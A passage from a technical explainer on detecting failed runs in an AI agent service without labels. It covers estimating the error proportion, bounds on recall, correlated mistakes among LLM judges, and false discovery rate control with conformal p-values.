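The loss in F1 is relative to a threshold at the true π. The new method narrowly came first on both measures. Its average rank for estimating π was 2.13, against 2.30 for MTT, and the differences in F1 loss varied widely between datasets. Perini and colleagues measured F1 only for the detectors that did best on each dataset at the true π, which an operator cannot identify without labels. In a quarter of cases, F1 was higher with the estimated π than with the true one. This can happen when a detector ranks examples imperfectly, because a slightly wrong cut-off may give a better balance of hits and mistakes.

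The estimate is off by 2.6 percentage points on average, which is a lot for a service with few errors. If π is 1% and the estimate is 3.6%, the service flags 3,600 runs, of which at most 1,000 are errors. The tests included datasets with higher proportions of errors, so the estimate may typically be closer when π is 1%. The 21 rivals didn't include a fixed guess, such as 5% for every dataset, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the data and how much from the assumption that errors are rare.

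The probabilities themselves were fairly reliable. They differed from the observed frequencies by less than five percentage points in over 76% of cases and never by more than ten. The method did worst on two standard datasets, *Arrhythmia* and *Shuttle*, where the true π lay in a range that the distribution made very unlikely. On three others the mean was also inaccurate, but the distribution was wide enough to include the true value. With only three detectors the probabilities became less reliable, while five worked fairly well. Changing the answers to the two questions made little difference to the average error. (The paper gives a range of 0.252 to 0.32 for this, which is presumably a misplaced decimal point, since the default result is 0.026.)

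### Carrying a known proportion to similar data

Sometimes people know π for one dataset and need it for a similar one. For example, an operator may have checked enough of one customer's runs to know that 1% fail, and then take on a second customer with the same kind of work. The second customer's runs may fail more often, so reusing the 1% figure could underestimate π.

*Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2022) introduces TRADE, which copies the shape of the normal scores' distribution from one customer to another instead of copying the proportion. TRADE removes the top 1% of the first customer's scores and treats the rest as normal. It then tries different thresholds on the second customer's scores, each time rescaling the scores below the threshold to run from 0 to 1. It keeps the threshold for which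 the distribution of these rescaled scores is most similar to that of the first customer's normal scores, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The share of the second customer's scores above that threshold is the estimate of π for that customer.

If both customers' normal scores have exactly the same shape, the estimate converges to the true value as the second customer's data accumulate. In practice, the shape must also change visibly with the threshold. Normal scores spread evenly over a range still look evenly spread after a threshold removes half of them, so many thresholds would match equally well.

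Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis tested TRADE with nine detectors on 206 pairs of datasets about water use in shops, ice on wind turbines and attacks on internet-connected devices. They gave more weight to the detectors whose score shapes matched best.

| Method | Average error in π, percentage points | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| Copying the known π | 7.5 | 0.29 |
| UNIFY, which converts scores to probabilities | 9.5 | 0.27 |
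| Otsu's method | 13.7 | 0.26 |

In 139 pairs, TRADE gave a better estimate of π than copying the old proportion did, and in 63 it gave a worse one. The gain in F1 was small, which suggests that the detectors' rankings limited the results more than the estimate of π did. In the tests on connected devices, π was always 1% in the second dataset and between 3% and 25% in the first. TRADE lost its advantage over UNIFY and Otsu's method as this gap grew, and both did better at the largest gaps. TRADE therefore works best when copying the old proportion would also be fairly accurate, but operators would most want to discover a large difference.

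### Two thresholds, and two rankings

No single threshold separates errors from normal items when their scores overlap, so *Rethinking Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Multiple Thresholding* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sets two. Items above the upper threshold are almost certainly errors, items below the lower one are almost certainly normal, and those in between remain undecided.

The Multi-T method sorts the scores and fits a straight line to the sorted curve. Normal scores should lie close to the line, while errors bend the curve upwards at the end. The method keeps the part before the bend, removes every score more than three standard deviations above that part's mean, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The highest remaining score becomes the lower threshold. The upper threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations, calculated from all the scores if errors seem rare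 and from the remaining scores if they seem common.

Liu, Lu and colleagues tested this on STL-10, a collection of photographs, treating one class at a time as normal and drawing between 5% and 40% of the images from other classes. They used two variants of F1, one weighted almost entirely towards precision (F0.1) and the other towards recall (F10).

| Method | F0.1 | F10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing rule for precision | 0.911 | 0.454 |
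| Best existing rule for recall | 0.382 | 0.967 |
| Multi-T | 0.840 | 0.869 |

Each existing rule did well on one measure and badly on the other. But Multi-T has a separate threshold for each purpose, so it is fairer to compare it with a pair of existing rules. Used as a pair, the two in the table would score 0.911 on one measure and 0.967 on the other, better than Multi-T on both. An operator couldn't have picked that pair without labels, so the result is still evidence for Multi-T, though weaker than it first appears.

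The main purpose of Multi-T is to improve the scores by retraining a detector on the items that are almost certainly normal. This raised the AUROC of one well-known detector on STL-10 from 0.62 to 0.93. Liu, Lu and colleagues warn that the method depends on a good initial ranking and may do worse on very small datasets or when normal items form several groups. Normal items would form several groups in an agent service with many kinds of task.

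*FlexUOD* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates π from the agreement between two rankings. One ranking uses each image's distance from the average image and works reasonably well at any π. The other uses suspected errors to adjust the images, which only works when there are enough real errors to find. The two rankings therefore agree more as π rises. FlexUOD uses the absolute value of their rank correlation, which lies between 0 and 1, directly as the estimate of π.

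No theory implies that a correlation of 0.3 means 30% of the images are errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues call the approach heuristic and support it with a plot for STL-10, in which the correlation rises roughly in line with π. In two examples where the true π was 5% and 30%, FlexUOD estimated 5.7% and 29.1%, while KARCH estimated 15.2% and 15.9%. The approach looks doubtful for rare errors, because even two unrelated rankings of 1,000 items have a correlation that typically differs from zero by about 0.03, which is three times a π of 1%.

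### Results outside the original tests

An operator cannot choose a rule from a published ranking with much confidence, because a rule's success in one study is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared FlexUOD with 12 existing rules on four image collections, averaging F1 over values of π from 1% to 50%. QMCD had ranked second for F1 in the tests by Perini, Bürkner and Klami, but came last on all four collections, with an F1 of 0.14 on STL-10. KARCH was the best existing rule on STL-10, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.69 for FlexUOD. CLF, described in PyThresh as the most robust rule, came 18th of 22 in both comparisons by Perini, Bürkner and Klami. Among the 12 rules compared with FlexUOD, it ranged from third on STL-10 to ninth on CIFAR-10. The studies differ in their data, detectors and error proportions, and most also include a new method by the same researchers.

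*ASTRA* (2026), a system that analyses astronomical data, provides a cleaner test. Its detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the bulk of the galaxies with a method that resists outliers, and flags galaxies that lie too far from it. The test used ten synthetic datasets of 3,000 galaxies each, with π chosen at random between 1% and 15% and kept hidden until the detector's results were in. The detector recovered π when the anomalies lay away from the bulk. Unlike the interquartile rule or Otsu's method, it can also flag nothing, but it did so in datasets where the anomalies looked ordinary, and so missed all of them. The synthetic galaxies also came from a family that the study had described in advance, so real data would be a harder test.

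*Just Ask Jev* (2026) compares setting the threshold by label-free estimation with setting it from a few labels, for a language-model detector of AI failures. The label-free method starts with a guess at π, uses it to adjust each item's probability of being a failure, takes the average of these probabilities as the new π, and repeats. The label-free method did not help. Using ten randomly chosen labelled items raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, while the best possible threshold would have given 0.85. However, ten random labels would rarely be enough for the service in the example, because when 1% of runs are errors, nine in ten such samples contain no errors.

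### Which assumption to accept

All these methods replace labels with assumptions. The MAD and interquartile rules assume a shape for normal scores, and Otsu's method assumes two groups of scores. Mixture models assume a shape for both normal items and errors, and the method of Perini, Bürkner and Klami also assumes that the most unusual clusters are the errors. TRADE assumes that two datasets resemble each other, and FlexUOD assumes that a relation seen in photographs holds for other data. The choice should therefore depend on which assumption is most plausible for the service.

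Running several rules with different assumptions is an easy way to see how much the estimate of π depends on the choice of rule. If they all give a π near 1%, the scores probably contain a clear gap, although the items above it may still be harmless. If the estimates range from 1% to 21%, as in the histogram above, the choice of rule determines the number of alarms.

Runs that have been checked and found normal allow a stronger test of a rule, because every alarm it raises on them is false. With exponential scores, the interquartile rule would flag about 48 of 1,000 such runs, a false-positive rate far above 1%. But operators who have these runs can set the threshold by rank and don't need the automatic rule. Without checked runs, an automatic rule seems more useful for choosing which runs people should look at first than for setting a permanent alarm.

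## What cannot be known about missed errors without labels

Without labels, operators could not determine π, the share of traffic that is errors, even if they had unlimited traffic and knew the exact distribution of normal runs. They therefore could not tell how many errors their detector missed.

### Two explanations for the same traffic

Write the distribution of the traffic as a mixture,

F = (1 − π)F₀ + πF₁

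where F₀ is the distribution of normal runs and F₁ that of errors. The operators can learn F from the traffic and F₀ from the calibration set, but they have no sample from F₁. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, this leaves π open. Anyone who counts some of the normal runs as errors instead gets a larger π and a different F₁, but the same F.

Suppose the detector scores each run low, middle or high and raises an alarm for high scores. Normal runs score low in 90% of cases, middle in 9% and high in 1%. The table shows one day's traffic and two ways to explain it.

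| Score | All runs | Errors if π = 1% | Errors if π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,100 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Middle | 9,400 | 490 | 850 |
| High (alarm) | 1,500 | 510 | 550 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Whether there are 1,000 errors or 5,000, the remaining 99,000 or 95,000 runs split 90 : 9 : 1, as normal runs should. The extra 4,000 errors get the three scores in the same proportions as normal runs, so the operators cannot tell the two cases apart. Fluent but false answers might behave like this. Recall is 51% if there are 1,000 errors and 11% if there are 5,000, and Blanchard and colleagues note that the data are even consistent with every run being an error. This ambiguity remains if F describes everything the operators record about a run, not just its score.

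### The condition that would determine π

The data do determine π if no part of the errors is distributed like normal runs. Formally, this means that no distribution Q and γ > 0 satisfy F₁ = (1 − γ)Q + γF₀. Blanchard and colleagues call such errors *proper novelties*, and later papers call the condition *irreducibility*. With three scores, it means that normal runs get at least one score that errors never get. The explanation with 1,000 errors meets the condition because no error scores low, but the one with 5,000 errors does not.

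Under irreducibility, π is the smallest value that fits the data. If f and f₀ are the densities of traffic and normal runs, then

π = 1 − (smallest value of f/f₀)

The method is to find the kind of run that has become rarest relative to the normal data, assume that all such runs are normal, and use them to calculate how many normal runs the traffic contains. In the table, the ratio is 89.1/90 = 0.99 for low scores, 9.4/9 = 1.04 for middle scores and 1.5/1 = 1.5 for high scores. The lowest ratio is 0.99, so π is 1%.

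Statisticians call this problem *mixture proportion estimation*. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues report in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) that almost all methods for it assume irreducibility or something stricter. If the assumption is false, their estimates of π stay too low however much data they use. In the example, these methods would give 1% when the true value was 5%.

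Zhu and colleagues describe several applications where irreducibility fails. In one, physicists know the energy spectrum of a radioactive source and want to estimate what share of the particles in a field measurement came from it. Background radiation covers all the energies that the source emits, so no energy identifies the source for certain, and the usual methods overestimate its share. In an agent service, the normal runs correspond to the source and the errors to the background. Irreducibility fails there if even the most ordinary-looking runs have some minimum chance of being errors. This seems likely for false answers, since a model can state a false date in the same way as a true one.

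Zhu and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. The operators need to know, for some kind of run, the highest probability that such a run is normal. If π is 5%, then 85,500 of the 89,100 low-scoring runs are normal, or 96.0%. Multiplying this by the ratio of 0.99 gives the correct share of normal runs, 95%. But the operators could learn the 96% only by having someone label low-scoring runs.

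The operators also can't test for irreducibility because, as Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, the condition concerns the leftover component of the mixture, which nobody observes. They propose an assumption that is easier to check. It requires several streams of traffic, such as several customers, that mix the same groups of runs in different proportions. Within each group, at least two measurements must be independent. The method searches for a weighted combination of the streams in which two measurements are independent, then tests that independence on held-out data. Failing the test counts against the assumption, but passing shows only that the data are compatible with it.

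### A range for recall

The identity from the start, q = π × recall + (1 − π)α, gives recall for any assumed value of π:

recall = (q − (1 − π)α) / π

The next table applies it to the running example, with a flag rate of 1.5% and a false-positive rate of exactly 1%.

| Assumed π | Errors a day | Errors caught | Errors missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505% | 505 | 505 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6% | 600 | 506 | 94 | 84% |
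| 1% | 1,000 | 510 | 490 | 51% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 520 | 1,480 | 26% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 550 | 4,450 | 11% |

The number of errors caught hardly changes from row to row, so precision stays between 34% and 37%. The operators can therefore estimate fairly well how many of their alarms are real, but they have almost no information about how many errors they miss.

The top row is a lower limit. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so

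π ≥ (q − α) / (1 − α)

which is 0.5/99, or 0.505%. Blanchard and colleagues derive this bound without any assumption about the errors. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study the same question for language models that label text. They prove that nobody can improve the bound from these two rates alone, because a detector that catches every error would produce exactly the same figures.

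A different threshold may give a tighter lower bound on π. If the operators in the three-score example also count middle scores as alarms, the flag rate is 10.9% and the false-positive rate is 10%, so π is at least 0.9/90, or 1%. With unlimited data, they could try every detector and keep the highest bound. Blanchard and colleagues show that this highest bound equals π if the errors are proper novelties, and is still a valid lower bound if they are not.

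Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper confidence bound on π can hold for all distributions, even if errors are proper novelties, because errors can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal runs. An exception is data that can take only a finite number of values. They also show that the worst-case average error of every estimator of π stays above some fixed level at any sample size. Practical estimators of π get around this by adding assumptions, which Perini and colleagues call "relatively strong".

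Outside knowledge can supply the missing limit. If the operators are sure that at most 2% of runs fail, the table gives a recall of at least 26%. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses clean data, mixed data and an upper bound on π to guarantee a detection rate. When they had no such bound, they tried nine estimators of π. Conversely, Chen and colleagues show that a known minimum recall limits π to at most q divided by that minimum. A guaranteed recall of 30% would mean that π is no more than 5%, though operators who could guarantee recall would have little need to estimate π.

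### When even the lower bound vanishes

These figures assume a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, but after calibration with 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.6%. If it is 0.5%, the lower bound on π rises to 1.0%, and if it is 1.6%, the bound falls to zero. At 95% confidence, the operators therefore can't rule out that the day's traffic contained no errors.

More calibration data helps with this part of the problem. With 10,000 runs and the threshold at the 100th-highest score, the false-positive rate is below about 1.17% with 95% confidence. The bound on π is then about 0.33%, or about 330 errors a day. The better bound, from counting middle scores as alarms, is harder to establish. With 1,000 calibration runs, an estimated false-positive rate of 10% could really be 11.6%, which is more than the flag rate of 10.9%, so that bound falls to zero as well.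 Raising it above zero takes about 3,000 runs.

Blanchard and colleagues give a version of the bound that allows for sampling error in both the normal data and the traffic, and that holds for a family of detectors at once. They note that, in theory, the bound is best when the detector flags almost all runs, leaving only the most ordinary. But few normal runs then remain for the comparison, so small errors in the estimated rates have a large effect on the bound.

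The bound also relies on normal traffic staying the same. If customers bring harder tasks and the false-positive rate rises to 1.5%, the calculation gives about 505 errors a day even though there may be none.

### Why normal data cannot limit misses

A threshold set from normal data limits false alarms whatever the errors look like, but it cannot limit misses in the same way. Any detector that doesn't flag everything, however good it is, has zero recall on errors that look like the normal runs it doesn't flag. If errors look like normal runs in general, its recall equals its false-positive rate.

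The usual substitute is to make the region where errors would go unflagged as small as possible. The operators choose the smallest region that holds 99% of normal runs, called a *minimum-volume set*, and flag everything outside it. This amounts to the familiar rule of flagging whatever is rare among normal data.

However, "smallest" depends on how one measures size. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes this choice explicit with a *reference distribution* μ. It defines an item as anomalous if the density of the data relative to μ is below a cut-off there, so what counts as anomalous depends on both μ and the cut-off. Many popular methods, including those based on nearest neighbours or Gaussian mixtures, implicitly take μ to be uniform.

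Suppose the durations of normal runs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, and operators set an alarm for any run outside the smallest region that contains 99% of normal runs. If they measure the region's size in minutes, it extends from zero to 46 minutes. If they use the logarithm of the duration, as analysts often do with skewed data, it extends from about 5 seconds to 66 minutes. Both rules have a false-positive rate of 1%, and the normal data give no reason to prefer either scale. However, the rule in minutes misses a run that crashes after two seconds, while the logarithmic rule misses one that gets stuck for 50 minutes.

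Steinwart and colleagues prove that finding a minimum-volume set is equivalent to training a classifier to separate the data from artificial points drawn from a reference distribution μ. These points take the place of the missing examples of errors, so the smallest region is the best choice only if real errors are distributed like μ. The equivalence also lets researchers compare detectors on unlabelled test data by how well they separate the data from the artificial points, but a good result is evidence of high recall only for errors that resemble those points.

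Blanchard and colleagues train a classifier to separate normal runs from traffic, but it has nothing to learn from if the traffic contains no errors. They therefore add a small share of uniformly distributed artificial points to the traffic. If there are no real errors, the classifier learns to find the artificial points and produces a minimum-volume set. If there are enough real errors, they outweigh the artificial points. This gives operators a sensible default but does not measure recall.

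### Estimating recall from agreement between detectors

A second detector can provide information that one detector cannot, if the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose that among errors, an alarm from one detector doesn't change the probability of an alarm from the other, and that the same holds among normal runs. If the detectors have flag rates q₁ and q₂ and false-positive rates α₁ and α₂, then

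share of runs that both flag = q₁q₂ + ((1 − π)/π) × (q₁ − α₁)(q₂ − α₂)

The operators can measure or estimate everything here except the error rate, π, so they can solve for it. If both detectors have a flag rate of 1.5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the number of runs they both flag each day should be about 437 if π is 0.6%, 270 if it is 1% and 70 if it is 5%. At these fixed rates, more overlap means that there are fewer errors and that each detector catches a larger share of them.

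*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) relies on a more general form of this result, which Hui and Walter published in 1980. They considered two imperfect tests given to two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the condition being tested for. In the agent service, the calibration set serves as a population without errors.

Without normal data, the operators need at least three detectors. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard model in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the model's key assumption is that the answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Three detectors have three recalls and three false-positive rates, which together with π make seven unknowns. Their alarms can combine in eight ways, whose frequencies add up to one, so there are also seven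 independent observations.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends the idea from yes-or-no answers to other measures of a model's error. The method needs no labels and assumes no particular shape for the data, but the inputs must divide into three parts that are independent given the true label. Steinhardt and Liang add that two parts are not enough for an exact answer, and that rare classes require many more samples. The method also identifies the groups without showing which one contains the errors, so someone still has to assume that the detectors are right more often than wrong.

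### Detectors that miss the same errors

Independence fails if some errors are harder to notice than others. In the earlier case with 5,000 errors, 4,000 look like normal runs. Suppose two detectors each independently catch 51% of the 1,000 visible errors and flag 1% of both the hidden errors and the normal runs. The detectors then have 270 flagged runs in common, exactly as many as if π were 1%, so the operators would conclude that recall is 51% when it is really 11%.

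The misses of these two detectors have a correlation of 0.41. Adding more detectors would not reveal the shared misses if every detector scores those errors as normal. The calibration set can show that the detectors share false alarms, but it contains no errors, so it cannot show that they share misses.

Some methods allow some dependence between detectors. Steinhardt and Liang divide errors into several subgroups and require independence only within each. But the detectors must respond differently to each subgroup, which rules out errors that look like normal runs. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) looks for groups of classifiers that depend on each other, but the data do not in general determine all the parameters of its model. Treating every correlation as unknown doesn't solve the problem either. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled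 data* (2023) explains that error rates alone do not determine the correlation between two classifiers' mistakes, which is a separate unknown in the equations for their agreement.

There is good evidence that language models used as judges make correlated mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. Their main group had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The mistakes of these judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so their combined votes were about as informative as those of 3.5 independent judges. They calculate this as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation.

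More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs from one benchmark, and their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These correlations cover every kind of mistake in comparing responses, so they are only roughly comparable with the 0.41 for missed errors above. Still, they make it hard to defend an estimate of recall that assumes independence.

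The evidence is mixed on whether judges from different companies are more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference for frontier models, with an average correlation of 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Using a different type of model may not ensure independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated mistakes, and that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model.

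Hossain and colleagues found that pairs of one frontier and one open-weight judge were more independent, with an average correlation of only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were right on only about two-thirds of the pairs they judged, and a service cannot know without labels whether its own detectors are equally independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both accuracy and shared mistakes. If errors are as rare as 1%, however, a randomly drawn set has to be large.

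### Consistency checks between judges

If two judges disagree about whether a run failed, at least one of them is mistaken, whether or not their errors are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this into a test. The user sets a requirement, such as more than 50% accuracy on every label. The test checks whether both judges could meet it under each possible combination of true label counts. If no combination allows this, at least one judge falls short of the requirement.

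Using grades that GPT-4 and a group of researchers gave to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, Corrada-Emmanuel showed that the two judges could not both be more than 50% accurate on every label. The test does not identify which judge is at fault, and it assumes that each question has a correct answer. A demonstration with only 25 items also gives little evidence of how often the test would be useful.

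The same logic gives the operators an upper limit on recall. Suppose two detectors each flag 1,500 runs a day, with an overlap of 270, and have false-positive rates of at most 1%. If both caught at least 80% of errors, the overlap would be about 380 runs or more, whatever the value of π. It is only 270, so at least one detector catches fewer than 80%. Repeating the calculation with other recall values shows that the worse detector's recall is at most 68%.

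Agreement between detectors, however strong, does not give a lower limit in the same way. Corrada-Emmanuel stresses that logical consistency cannot show that agreeing judges are right. Two copies of the same detector never disagree, so they would pass a consistency check even if both missed almost every error.

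## Controlling the share of alarms that are false

Without labels, the operators cannot tell how many errors they miss, but they can say more about how many of their alarms are real. Precision follows from three quantities:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The denominator is the flag rate q, and precision in the running example is 34%.

### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

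The table shows precision for a detector that catches 51% of errors. Keeping recall fixed is optimistic, because a threshold that produces fewer false alarms usually also catches fewer errors.

| Error proportion π | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |

If errors become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. People tend to overlook this when they judge a detector only by its false-positive and false-negative rates, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

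*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how the rarity of intrusions limits a detector's precision. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of only 66%, and one that catches 70% has a precision of 58%. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and the detector examines records in groups of ten, it raises 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One security officer could investigate them all, but Axelsson expected that the officer would soon stop taking them seriously. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, and had no experiments on security staff.

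Axelsson then compared published detectors with a standard of 70% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The anomaly detectors all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while the best of the other detectors came close to the standard. He concluded that false alarms should be measured against the number of intrusions expected, not the number of harmless events.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

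Operators who care about precision can control it directly, usually by setting a limit on the *false discovery rate*. This is the expected share of alarms that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) controls this rate for a batch of n items.

1. Compute a p-value for each item and sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Give the k-th lowest p-value a limit of target × k/n.
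3. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is within its limit.
4. Raise an alarm for the k items with the lowest p-values.

Suppose the operators compute conformal p-values for ten runs from their 1,000 calibration runs and set a target of 10%.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit, 10% × k/10 | Within limit? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
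| 3 | 0.036 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.550 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.730 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | no | no |

The largest rank within its limit is 5, so the first five runs raise an alarm, including the third, even though it exceeds its own limit.

*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) explains that the procedure estimates the share of alarms that are false at each possible cut-off. If all ten runs were normal, a p-value cut-off of 0.047 would produce 0.47 false alarms on average. Dividing by the five alarms gives an estimate of 9.4%, which is within the target. Including the sixth run would raise the estimate to 10 × 0.072/6, or 12%.

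The estimate is too high on average because it treats every run as normal, when only a share 1 − π of them are. The false discovery rate is therefore at most (1 − π) × target, and the operators don't need to know π. The cut-off depends on the p-values in the batch. If the other nine had all been high, the first run would have needed a p-value of 0.01 or less to raise an alarm.

### Many p-values from one calibration set

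The original proof requires independent p-values, but p-values from the same calibration set are correlated. If the calibration runs happen to score low, every new run looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with m calibration runs, the p-values of any two normal runs have a correlation of 1/(m + 2), or about 0.001 when m is 1,000.

Even such a small correlation can invalidate a test that adds up evidence over a whole batch. One such test is Fisher's combination test, which merges all the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any errors. When the test is meant to give a false warning 5% of the time, a large-sample formula gives an actual rate of 20.5% for a batch three times as large as the calibration set, and about 43% for the 100,000 runs in the example.

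The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't have this problem, because it tolerates a form of positive dependence defined in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Roughly, a higher p-value for one normal run never makes high p-values for the batch as a whole less likely. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values satisfy this condition if the scores are continuous and normal runs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. The limit of (1 − π) × target therefore still holds. Deng and Fu extend the proof to tied scores if each run gets its own independent random number to break ties.

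### Storey's correction

When many items in a batch are errors, the factor 1 − π makes the procedure stricter than necessary. Storey's correction estimates the share of normal items and relaxes the target accordingly. It uses the fact that normal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while errors mostly have low ones. For a chosen level λ, the estimate is

estimated share of normal items = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (n × (1 − λ))

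In the table, three p-values are above 0.5, so the estimate is 4/5, or 80%. Dividing the 10% target by 0.8 raises it to 12.5%. The limit for the sixth run is then 0.075, so that run raises an alarm too.

With Storey's correction, the procedure can miss its original target when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues prove that it still meets that target with conformal p-values. The correction helps very little for a service where 1% of runs fail. Even a perfect estimate of the share of normal runs would raise the target only from 10% to 10.1%, and with 1,000 calibration runs, chance moves the estimate by about three percentage points either way.

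### The smallest possible p-value

The size of the calibration set matters much more when errors are rare. With 1,000 calibration runs, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. In a batch of 10,000 runs with a 10% target, the limit for rank k is k/100,000, which doesn't reach 1/1,001 until k is 100. The procedure therefore raises either no alarms or at least 100. It raises alarms if, for example, 100 runs score above every calibration run, or 200 runs have p-values of at most 2/1,001.

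On average, about ten normal runs in such a batch score above the whole calibration set, so about 90 errors must also score that high to bring the total to 100. A batch of 10,000 contains 100 errors, and the example's detector catches only 51 of them even at a false-positive rate of 1%. The procedure would therefore almost never raise an alarm.

A larger or smaller batch doesn't help, because the requirement is a share of the batch:

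smallest share that can raise an alarm = 1 / (target × (m + 1))

With 1,000 calibration runs and a 10% target, this is 1%, or 1,000 of a day's 100,000 runs. It falls to 100 runs a day with 10,000 calibration runs, and to 10 a day with 100,000. Bashari and colleagues cite this need for very small p-values as a reason not to rely on a small calibration set, even a perfectly clean one.

Randomised p-values can fall below 1/(m + 1), but they add little information. Deng and Fu simulated batches of 1,000 items, half of them errors, with 19 calibration scores and a 5% target. Without randomisation, the procedure could raise alarms only if all 1,000 items scored above every calibration score. With independent random numbers, it raised at least one alarm in 31% of batches and kept the false discovery rate at 2.5%. When Deng and Fu gave the smallest random numbers to the highest scores, the number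 of alarms stayed the same but the false discovery rate rose to 31%.

The limit can also make the number of alarms from the service change abruptly. Suppose a faulty update makes 5,000 of a day's runs fail, all scoring above every normal run, and the other 95,000 runs are normal. The procedure raises no alarms on an ordinary day, but now it uses a cut-off of about 0.5% and raises roughly 475 false alarms alongside the 5,000 real ones. Fewer than 9% of all alarms are false, which meets the target, but every alarm on a run that the update didn't affect is false. The guarantee applies only to the whole list of alarms, so operators who recognise one large group of failures can't assume that 90% of the remaining alarms are real.

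### Bounds on the actual share of false alarms

The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false, averaged over calibration sets and batches. A procedure that raises no alarms on nine days and only false ones on the tenth has a rate of 10%. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the guarantee on this rate no longer holds if people change the target after seeing the results, for example from 5% to 10% because 5% gave too few alarms.

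One remedy is to use the uniform bounds of Bates and colleagues to compute stricter p-values that are valid for most individual calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration runs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.0010 to 0.0046. Any alarms in the batch of 10,000 runs would then have to number at least 460, instead of at least 100.

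Song and colleagues instead put an upper limit on the share of false alarms that actually occurred. The ranks of normal runs among calibration runs follow the same joint distribution whatever the detector, so a computer can simulate them with uniform random numbers. The method has three steps:

1. Simulate many batches of normal runs and count how many fall below each p-value cut-off.
2. Find a curve that stays above these counts at every cut-off in, for example, 95% of the simulations.
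3. Divide the curve's height at the chosen cut-off by the number of alarms there.

Because the curve covers every cut-off at once, the operators can look at the results before choosing one. Song and colleagues also tighten the limit by estimating the maximum number of runs that could be normal, and by using the fact that loosening the cut-off cannot add more false alarms than it adds alarms in total.

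The shape of the curve matters because only small p-values lead to alarms. An earlier method added the same margin at every cut-off, which is larger than necessary at low cut-offs. In a comparison with 100 calibration and 100 test items, curves with a smaller margin there gave much tighter limits. Song and colleagues also tested their method on real data about which drugs bind to which proteins. Over 100 experiments, the limits were consistently above the true share of false selections. These experiments selected promising drugs rather than finding anomalies, but both uses rely on the same simulated distribution.

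For the service, 1,000 calibration runs are too few to rule out that all 1,500 daily alarms are false. With 10,000 runs, the upper limit on the share of false alarms is about 78%, at 95% confidence. These figures are for one fixed threshold, so a limit that holds at every threshold would be somewhat higher than 78%.

### Alarms that cannot wait for a batch

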